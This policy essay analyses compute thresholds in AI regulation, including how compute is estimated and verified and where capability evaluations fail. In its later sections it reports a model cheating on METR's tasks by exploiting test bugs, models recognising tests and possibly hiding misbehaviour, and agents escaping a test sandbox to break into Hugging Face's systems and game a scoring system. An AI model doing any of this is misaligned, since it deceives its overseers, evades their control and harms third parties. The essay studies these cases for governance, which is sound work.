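Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a 90-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Some of the text comes from a much larger model, and the new model is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Its training takes about 8.1 × 10^24 operations and costs about $6 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The table also shows the outcome for the same company using 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $140 million.

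| Logical form | Rule | Model at 8.1 × 10^24 | Same company at 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Executive Order 14110, lighter state duties | Missed | Covered |
| Compute and cost | SB 1047 | Missed | Covered |
| Compute and revenue | Heavier state duties | Missed | Missed |
| Compute or designation | EU AI Act | Covered only if designated | Covered unless rebutted |

A second condition added with "and" can only narrow a rule's scope, while one added with "or" can only widen it. The revenue test, an "and" condition, spares smaller companies from the heavier duties but cannot catch a dangerous model that the compute test missed. Designation, an "or" condition, can catch such a model if the regulator learns about it. In this example, lowering the American threshold to the EU's 10^25 would still leave the smaller model outside every compute-based rule.

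## How well training compute tracks capability, and how the line ages

In the last example, no compute-based rule covers a model trained with 8.1 × 10^24 operations, despite its skill at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Such models would be rare if capability closely followed training compute, but a fixed threshold will miss more of them each year if the link is loose or weakens over time.

### The case for compute and Hooker's objection

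The best evidence that training compute tracks capability concerns loss, a measure of prediction error. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI compared 231 language models and found that larger training runs clearly went with lower loss. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) reproduce this result in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, which they wrote as outside experts for the European Commission's research centre. Lennart Heim also wrote the 2024 defence of compute thresholds with Leonie Koessler, so the two works are not independent.

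Training compute is less closely linked to what models can do. According to Erben and colleagues, it correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem for regulators, who worry about particular tasks such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid.

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as an initial filter. Capability tests come too late for that purpose, and nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that trains with less of it usually ends up with a weaker model.

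In a 2024 paper, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker disputed the use of compute thresholds. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, she questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. They reply that she overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is only to select models for closer examination. That examination determines what the developer has to do.

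This reply, like the one to Newsom's veto message, does little to address dangerous models below the threshold, which may never get the closer examination. Heim and Koessler say other rules partly cover those models, and they expect the link between compute and risk to shift gradually.

CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, instead criticizes the AI Act's compute thresholds as "unidimensional" and as a departure from the Act's original design, which defined AI systems by context and without reference to any particular technology. Rules written around one way of building models tend to work less well when developers adopt another, and developers began to do so soon after the Act became law.

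### Capability from cheaper sources

Small models have become much better at some tasks with very little compute. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% accuracy. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised the accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

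Neither model matched the old 80%, and small models still seem less flexible than large ones across different subjects. Broad ability therefore appears to need a large pre-training run, while a single skill may not. This makes a compute threshold less suited to catching one dangerous skill than to catching generally powerful models.

Methods that teach a model which answers people prefer use even less compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that the research institute AllenAI used 5 × 10^20 FLOP to apply one to its Tülu 405B model. Training the underlying model had taken about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 80,000 times as much. The average score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that such methods can greatly improve specific capabilities that matter for systemic risk.

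Reinforcement learning has become more important since 2024. After pre-training, the developer has the model attempt many problems and adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this stage, whereas fine-tuning had usually added about 1%. Erben and colleagues admit that a year earlier they would probably not have predicted the change.

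The EU counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but this may still understate how much that training improves a model. If a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP followed R1's proportions, reinforcement learning would add 2 × 10^24, bringing the total exactly to the threshold. The model's reasoning could improve far more than one would normally expect from a 25% increase in compute.

Epoch AI found a similar shift among the leading models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, but Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5.

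One such pair cannot overturn a trend that covers a 100-million-fold increase in compute over about a decade. But a compute threshold has to separate models that are fairly close together near the top of that range. Compute can correlate strongly with capability across the whole range and still rank the leading models badly, just as height predicts basketball ability much better in the general population than among professionals.

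Erben and colleagues wrote that compute-based governance would fail entirely if developers kept reusing the same pre-trained models and improved them with later training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this at the time. GPT-5 is a partial sign, although developers have generally used their efficiency gains to train larger models, and many were building much bigger computing clusters. More reinforcement learning could also push total compute up again.

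Models can also improve by using more compute after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^16. None of this counts as training compute, so a user can buy better performance after the developer has finished the count without changing the model's legal classification.

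Distillation causes a different problem, because the smaller model gains abilities produced by a larger model's training. Regulators could add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total, but that would overcorrect. If training the larger model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, every model distilled from it would be above the EU threshold, however small. Erben and colleagues know of no reliable way to work out what share of the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total.

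On this evidence, compute remains a reasonable guide to which new models will have broad abilities, but Hooker's warning about obsolescence looks stronger than it did in 2024. The evidence from 2026 is thin because there are few public estimates of training compute for closed models released that year. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that companies have not officially published exact figures for proprietary models, so outsiders rely on estimates. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had described its training in detail. The European Commission should know more than researchers, since developers must send it an estimate for each model above the threshold.

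### Two ways to estimate compute

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because the chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and take about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Someone who knew the number of chips, their peak speed and the 67 days, but not the utilisation, would estimate 1.9 × 10^25 operations if they assumed 20% and 5.7 × 10^25 if they assumed 60%.

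A wrong assumption about the number format can also double or halve an estimate of training compute, because chips run roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The parameter-based method uses the formula from earlier, six times the parameters times the training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. A model that uses all 400 billion would take ten times as much compute, which is well above the threshold.

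The formula also leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a text to each other, which grows with the length of the text. The omission rarely matters much. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.8 × 10^25, a difference of less than 7%.

Reinforcement learning can cause far larger errors in compute estimates. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. An estimate that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models trained by attempting problems also generate text before learning from it, so the calculation needs a separate term for the compute used to generate that text.

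The hardware-based method automatically includes all this work, as long as it runs on chips whose use the developer can track. But it cannot easily separate the work the law counts from the work it excludes, such as evaluations run on the same chips.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and earlier research they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. The team recommends reporting both estimates and taking their geometric mean. If one method gives 9 × 10^24 and the other 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold.

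The mean's closeness to both estimates does not show that it is accurate, because any average of two numbers lies between them, and both methods could leave out the same work. The Commission chose a simpler rule, which lets developers choose a method and aims for accuracy within 30%. That margin is smaller than the average gap between the two methods, so the choice of method could decide whether a borderline model crosses the threshold.

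A more basic difficulty is that some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could then fall to as little as 0.16, based on a 38-fold saving in energy. But a model can use less energy without performing fewer operations, so it is doubtful whether such a model should count as 38 times smaller.

For ordinary training runs, a twofold error equals only about six months of growth at the fourfold yearly pace mentioned earlier.

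### What an outsider can verify

A regulator can easily check a declared figure by asking for both estimates and comparing them. It could add a third estimate based on the electricity used in training. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules.

That tolerance is too wide for the cases that matter most. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9 × 10^24, which is about a third of the true figure and below the EU threshold. The developer also supplies the inputs to both calculations, so it could invent a consistent set. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting.

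Cloud providers offer a more independent check. Their billing and maintenance records already show how many chips a customer rented, for how long and with what network connections. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several months would strongly suggest a large training run. But the records give only an upper limit on the run's size, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work.

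A determined developer could also split its training between several cloud providers. The check is weaker still when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as at Google. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators would often need help from other governments. It is also unclear whether the AI Act gives EU regulators the authority to demand cloud records.

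Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Regulators could use the reports on cloud customers and large clusters that Executive Order 14110 called for. They could also map clusters from public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Employees could report violations if the law protected them.

Another proposal is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could expose a false declaration, but it would also flag an honest developer who used a better training method or distilled from a good teacher model. The check becomes less useful as the link between compute and performance weakens.

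Researchers and journalists have much less information. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100 chips. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months. At 20% to 60% utilisation, a run of that length would use between 8 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outsider who knew only the number of chips could not be sure that GPT-4 was above 10^25.

Outsiders can therefore verify compute only in part. A cloud provider can confirm the rough scale of a run on its own machines, and a regulator with good access can catch careless mistakes, but neither can rule out a false figure close to the threshold.

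### Why a fixed number ages

Suppose a certain level of capability took 10^25 FLOP to reach in 2023, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. If *g* is the yearly improvement in efficiency, the compute needed after *t* years is

10^25 ÷ *g*^*t*

With *g* = 3, the requirement falls to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. By 2026, a developer could match the 2023 model with about 4% of the compute and stay well below the EU threshold.

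Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. Ho and colleagues estimated in their 2024 work that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from five to fourteen months. The interval makes a large difference over three years:

| Time for the requirement to halve | Improvement per year | Compute needed in 2026 for a 10^25 model of 2023 |
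|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^22 |

These estimates use models published up to 2023 and measure how well those models predict text. They do not cover later gains from reinforcement learning. Measuring efficiency at the scale of today's largest models would require training many models of that size in slightly different ways, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. They add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so even an accurate average could mislead a regulator about any particular year.

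The leverage ratio does not have this problem because it compares two quantities that grow together. A bank with an exposure measure of 1,000 needs 30 of Tier 1 capital. If inflation and new business double its exposure to 2,000, it needs 60, and regulators don't have to change the rule. The 3% minimum could still become unsuitable, for example if banks' assets became riskier, but growth alone does not make it so. The fixed asset thresholds in American banking law do need updating, and Congress has replaced the $50 billion figure.

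Regulators could also make a compute threshold relative. Erben and colleagues consider setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. After a year of fourfold growth, the largest run would use 2 × 10^27 and the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, so the rule would still cover models near the front.

The comparison with the leverage ratio is imperfect because a bank's requirement depends on its own balance sheet, while a developer's status under a relative threshold would depend on another company's model. A single enormous training run could release several competitors from their duties. Developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading laboratory could time its announcements to move the threshold. The threshold would also stay the same if leading models became more capable without using more compute, as seems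 to have happened with GPT-5.

"Effective compute" would address that last weakness by adjusting a model's compute for the efficiency of its training. With raw compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Raw compute is attractive because it avoids the judgements about individual models that effective compute would require.

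### Reasons to lower the line and reasons to raise it

The two growth rates lead to opposite recommendations. If efficiency triples each year, a regulator that wanted to keep covering models as capable as a 10^25 model from 2023 would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 by 2026. If the training compute of leading models started at the same 10^25 and quadrupled each year, it would reach 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026, more than 1,700 times that lowered threshold, and a regulator that wanted to cover only the leading models would have to raise the threshold.

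The case for lowering the threshold is that a dangerous capability remains dangerous as it gets cheaper and, if anything, becomes more so because more people can afford it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2023 would give the same help in 2026, even if ten better models existed by then.

But a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would cover far more models, many of them old or plainly harmless. Regulators could exempt models released before a certain date, but this would complicate the rule. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and rely on other kinds of regulation once a capability had spread.

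The case for raising the threshold rests mainly on the number of models. Erben and colleagues forecast how many would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to plan a regulator's staffing around. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months, which suggests an outcome near the bottom of that range.

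Far fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP, but the forecast cited earlier puts the number above 200 by 2030, which suggests that a threshold at that level would face the same pressure within a few years.

The number of models above the threshold matters because each evaluation takes specialists and time. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a regulator can examine 15 models thoroughly and 60 cross the threshold, it must either examine each one less carefully or choose among them by some other method. As more models cross the threshold, the duties also reach smaller companies, for which they are a heavier burden.

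Society may also adapt. Once companies have used AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software, a model that could exploit those weaknesses is less dangerous. Heim and Koessler mention such adaptation as a factor in where the threshold should be, along with the number and abilities of malicious actors. These factors could also change in ways that increase the risk.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Raising the threshold as the leading models advance gives regulators early knowledge of new capabilities, while lowering it as training becomes more efficient keeps known dangers under supervision. The AI Act's definition suggests the first purpose, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. A single number cannot serve both purposes for long. A threshold fixed at 10^25 gradually gets worse at each, because it covers more models that are well behind the most advanced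 and misses more that have reached the capabilities leading models had in 2023.

### The EU debate on revising 10^25

The Commission can update the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. He says experts including Yoshua Bengio, who is known for warning about AI risks, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Act already has a rebuttal procedure, so they presumably wanted a clearer or easier one. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

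Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They thought 10^25 covered too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. Industry lobbying in Germany produced the same figure. The outside experts mainly wanted regulators to focus on the most advanced models, while the two governments wanted relief for domestic firms, but both aims led to a higher threshold.

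Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would offset growth in compute only briefly. At fourfold growth a year, leading models use ten times as much compute after about 20 months. EU lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023, so by August 2025 a threshold of 10^26 would have been roughly as high relative to leading models as 10^25 was when they agreed. By December 2026, the equivalent threshold would be 6.4 × 10^26. This explains the recommendation of frequent reviews, though each change would make it harder for developers to know which rules will apply to a model they are still planning.

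The higher threshold would also exempt some very capable models. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would match one that needed about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023, far more than the original threshold was meant to exempt.

The Commission has moved slowly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note put the criteria for systemic risk on a separate, lower-priority list, and it was unclear whether the Commission would still adopt them in 2026. By April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and national governments had urged it to.

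The threshold still appears to be 10^25 in late 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that year through the Digital Omnibus, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Omnibus's purpose as dealing with problems such as missing standards and the creation of national authorities. In November, the Commission's AI Office briefed an advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and member states received a similar technology briefing two days later. Uuk's account of the two meetings mentions no decision on the threshold.

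The order in which the Commission updates the threshold and the criteria for systemic risk could matter as much as the number it chooses. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP first, a new model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class. To include the model, the Commission would have to designate it individually under the old criteria.

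## What evaluations miss and whether a compute line would catch it

To designate such a model, the Commission would need evidence of what it can do, and much of that evidence would come from evaluations, which have errors of their own. A backstop adds most when it fails in different cases from the measure it backs up. The leverage ratio, for example, still works when a bank's risk weights are wrong, as long as its accounts are right. A compute threshold could similarly catch models that evaluators misjudge, if most of those models took a lot of compute to train.

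### How much depends on the tester

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR expresses the result as a 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which by METR's definition means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate depends on how it treats those attempts:

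| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

A single evaluation of GPT-5.6 produced estimates that differ by a factor of about 24. The lowest puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When 17 banks calculated the capital required for one trading portfolio, the largest answer was only about three times the smallest.

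None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the tasks as set. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might care more about whether a model can find and exploit flaws in a system, and cheating of this kind is some evidence that it can. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That may well be correct, but it is a judgement of the model's likely ability, not a measurement. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have started from different data.

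OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The EU's AI Office has proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from developers, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Greater independence would reduce any pressure to choose the most convenient estimate, but evaluators would still have to choose an estimate.

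### Test software and faulty questions

Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% with one set of software and 99.9% with another.

The standard software is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The alternative preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% on the standard software and 96.7% on the alternative, so the software made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

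ARC Prize reports both results because the standard software allows a fair comparison between companies, while the alternative shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging risk, because attackers will not restrict themselves to a neutral interface. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described an effect in GPT-5.6 Sol similar to the one in Astra.

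Readers can easily mix up such results. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it, like much of the press, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the standard software. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

Sometimes the questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after experts had screened out unsuitable ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features the task had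 not requested.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real improvement.

The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which means it had seen them in training. Leaked answers make a model look stronger than it is, so a single score can contain this error as well as the one from faulty tests, which make the model look weaker.

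OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken too. AI-assisted reviewers counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in how people regard them, but it published detailed examples from the first audit that others can check. It also acknowledges that flawed evaluations can distort the case for a model's safety.

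These tests measure programming skill. Tests for dangerous skills may leak less if developers keep them private, but that also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, its results will understate the risk even when every question is sound. But a model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, concludes that recognising a test and changing behaviour in response can diverge considerably.

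This possibility makes a good result harder to interpret. METR took some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether that has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

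Bank supervisors faced a similar problem when banks shrank their balance sheets for the reporting date, and responded by requiring averages over the whole quarter. The nearest equivalent for AI would be monitoring a model throughout its ordinary use, which can correct a misleading test result, but only after people have started using the model.

### When the results come too late

A developer can estimate a model's compute before training begins, but a full evaluation may have to wait until training finishes. Any harm during training or testing would occur before the developer has the results that might have helped prevent it.

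In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into an outside company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI had started reinforcement learning for its new research models in May and June. By late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent getting internet access it was not supposed to have, but the warning did not lead to an effective response.

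The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found the cause on 20 July, following a security alert the day before.

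An evaluation before release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the research model, so testing had no release deadline. The evaluation also created some of the danger, because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The most useful precautions were therefore better isolation and monitoring, which OpenAI could have put in place without waiting for test results.

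A rule based on compute could have applied in time. Outsiders do not know how much compute the research model took, but a model on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI would have known the approximate figure before training it. But the threshold would have helped contain the agent only if a law had used it to require precautions during training and testing.

Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. That threshold is based on capability, but for a model still being planned, compute could provide a first estimate of whether it will meet the threshold.

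The incident also made the evaluation a less reliable measure of the models' ability. According to Forlini, outside investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the tasks, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get those answers past the scoring system. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The hardest tasks reveal the most about the limits of a model's ability, but here they also attracted the most cheating. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating attempts similarly removed the data from several long tasks.

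### A benchmark index for the EU

Regulators could reduce the effect of errors in individual tests by combining several. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest an index that would do this under the AI Act. They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's research centre, and the proposal is not the Commission's position. The index would give the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities a numerical test, which the Commission had not adopted when it published its guidelines.

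Each benchmark in the index should be widely accepted, publicly available and affordable to run. It should measure general ability or add a skill that the others lack. It should also leave room for improvement, so the proposal excludes a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. The suggested set has six:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects
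- GPQA-diamond, difficult questions that can take an expert over half an hour
- the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks
- parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which the model works as an agent

To choose the weights, the regulator first adjusts the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread across a large group of models. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination capturing the most variation between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this with four of the benchmarks and 33 models. The best combination captured 69% of the variation and gave the benchmarks nearly equal weights, from 23% to 26%. Converted back to ordinary scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

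index = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The index has no natural passing mark, so the regulator chooses a reference model that it considers just advanced enough to include. The proposal illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose scores of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 give an index of about 0.98, or 0.99 before rounding. Any model with a higher index would count as having high-impact capabilities.

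The index and the compute threshold can give conflicting results. Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52, well below GPT-4o, although its training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP puts it above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 1.11, above GPT-4o. With 72 billion parameters, it would need about 23 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, about 50% more than Llama 3.1 used.

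To save money, developers would run the tests in stages. A model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and the agent benchmarks would come last. The percentages are only illustrative, but stopping early could miss a capable model. In the trial, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from the bottom because it kept reaching its token limit before submitting an answer. Its faulty MMLU-Pro score of 49.9% would have ended testing at the first stage.

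Hobbhahn and colleagues describe this as a failure of their test setup and present the trial as a proof of concept. To test how sensitive the ranking was to random errors, they added noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points, which reversed the order of only about 4% of model pairs. But the faulty setup lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores on all four benchmarks, so averaging them did not reduce the error as it would with random noise.

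Under the proposal, the regulator would update the benchmarks, the passing mark and the testing instructions every six months. These updates seem necessary because HumanEval may already have been too easy by May 2025, and OpenAI's audit has since undermined SWE-bench Verified. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Older models can drop out of the class as the passing mark rises, whereas a fixed compute threshold keeps them in it.

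A developer that wants to avoid the Act's heavier duties has a reason to score badly. The proposal contains several safeguards against deliberate underperformance:

- Developers may not train on the test questions, either to raise or to lower a score. Regulators would look for violations through statistical analysis and reports from whistleblowers.
- The regulator specifies in detail how to run each test.
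- If the regulator gets a much better result with the method a developer claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers might take a low score as evidence of a weak model. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that a developer could avoid this reputational harm by honestly reporting to the regulator a lower score obtained with neutral software, while advertising a higher one obtained with its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, advertises the 99.9% result. A regulator could respond by counting the highest score a developer publishes anywhere.

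None of these safeguards would detect a model that performs worse because it recognises the test. If the regulator repeated the test in the same way, it would probably get the same misleading result.

### Which failures a compute threshold would catch

A compute threshold catches an evaluation failure if it still covers the model when the evaluation is wrong or late. It does not correct the result. On that definition, the failures sort as follows:

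| What goes wrong | Does a compute threshold still cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Test software hides part of a large model's ability | Yes |
| Faulty questions lower a large model's score | Yes |
| A large model behaves differently during tests | Yes |
| A large model causes harm before evaluators finish | Yes, if the rule applies from the start of training |
| General tests miss a small model's dangerous skill | No |
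| A small model improves after testing | No |
| The developer gives false information | Not reliably |
| Misleading test results support a rebuttal in the EU | No, once the Commission accepts it |

The threshold covers the first four cases because training compute does not depend on how anyone runs a test. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is the same whether it scores 62.7% or 99.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is the same whether METR chooses 11.3 or 270 hours. Compute estimates also have errors, but uncertainty about number format or chip utilisation has no obvious connection with a faulty test question.

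Most of these examples involve leading models, which are also the models researchers examine most closely. Evaluators may misjudge smaller models just as often without anyone noticing, so we can't conclude from these examples that evaluations fail mainly where a compute threshold can help.

Small models with dangerous skills can escape both measures. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that a model can trail the leaders on general benchmarks and still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. A general reasoning test might also miss a model's ability to work out dangerous biological information. The 90-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which is very good at exploiting software vulnerabilities, could therefore have an average index score and fall below 10^25 FLOP.

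The two measures miss this model for different reasons, so a regulator could fix one without fixing the other. Vanschoren recommends combining capability measures with safety benchmarks for particular dangers, designed with specialists such as biologists and cybersecurity experts. He would reserve the most expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The second condition could cover some small models, but only if developers know and disclose how people will use them.

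It is hard to say how many such models exist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises a finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. This suggests a problem outside the largest general-purpose models, but the figure does not show how much compute the tools used or how dangerous they would be in practice.

In other cases, one cause can defeat both measures. A developer usually supplies the compute estimate and much of the evaluation evidence, so if it wants to avoid regulation, it can understate its compute and run weak tests.

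The EU's rebuttal procedure lets a developer just above 10^25 FLOP use benchmark results to argue that its model does not belong in the class the compute threshold put it in. If poor test software produced those results and the Commission accepts them, the model leaves that class because of an evaluation error.

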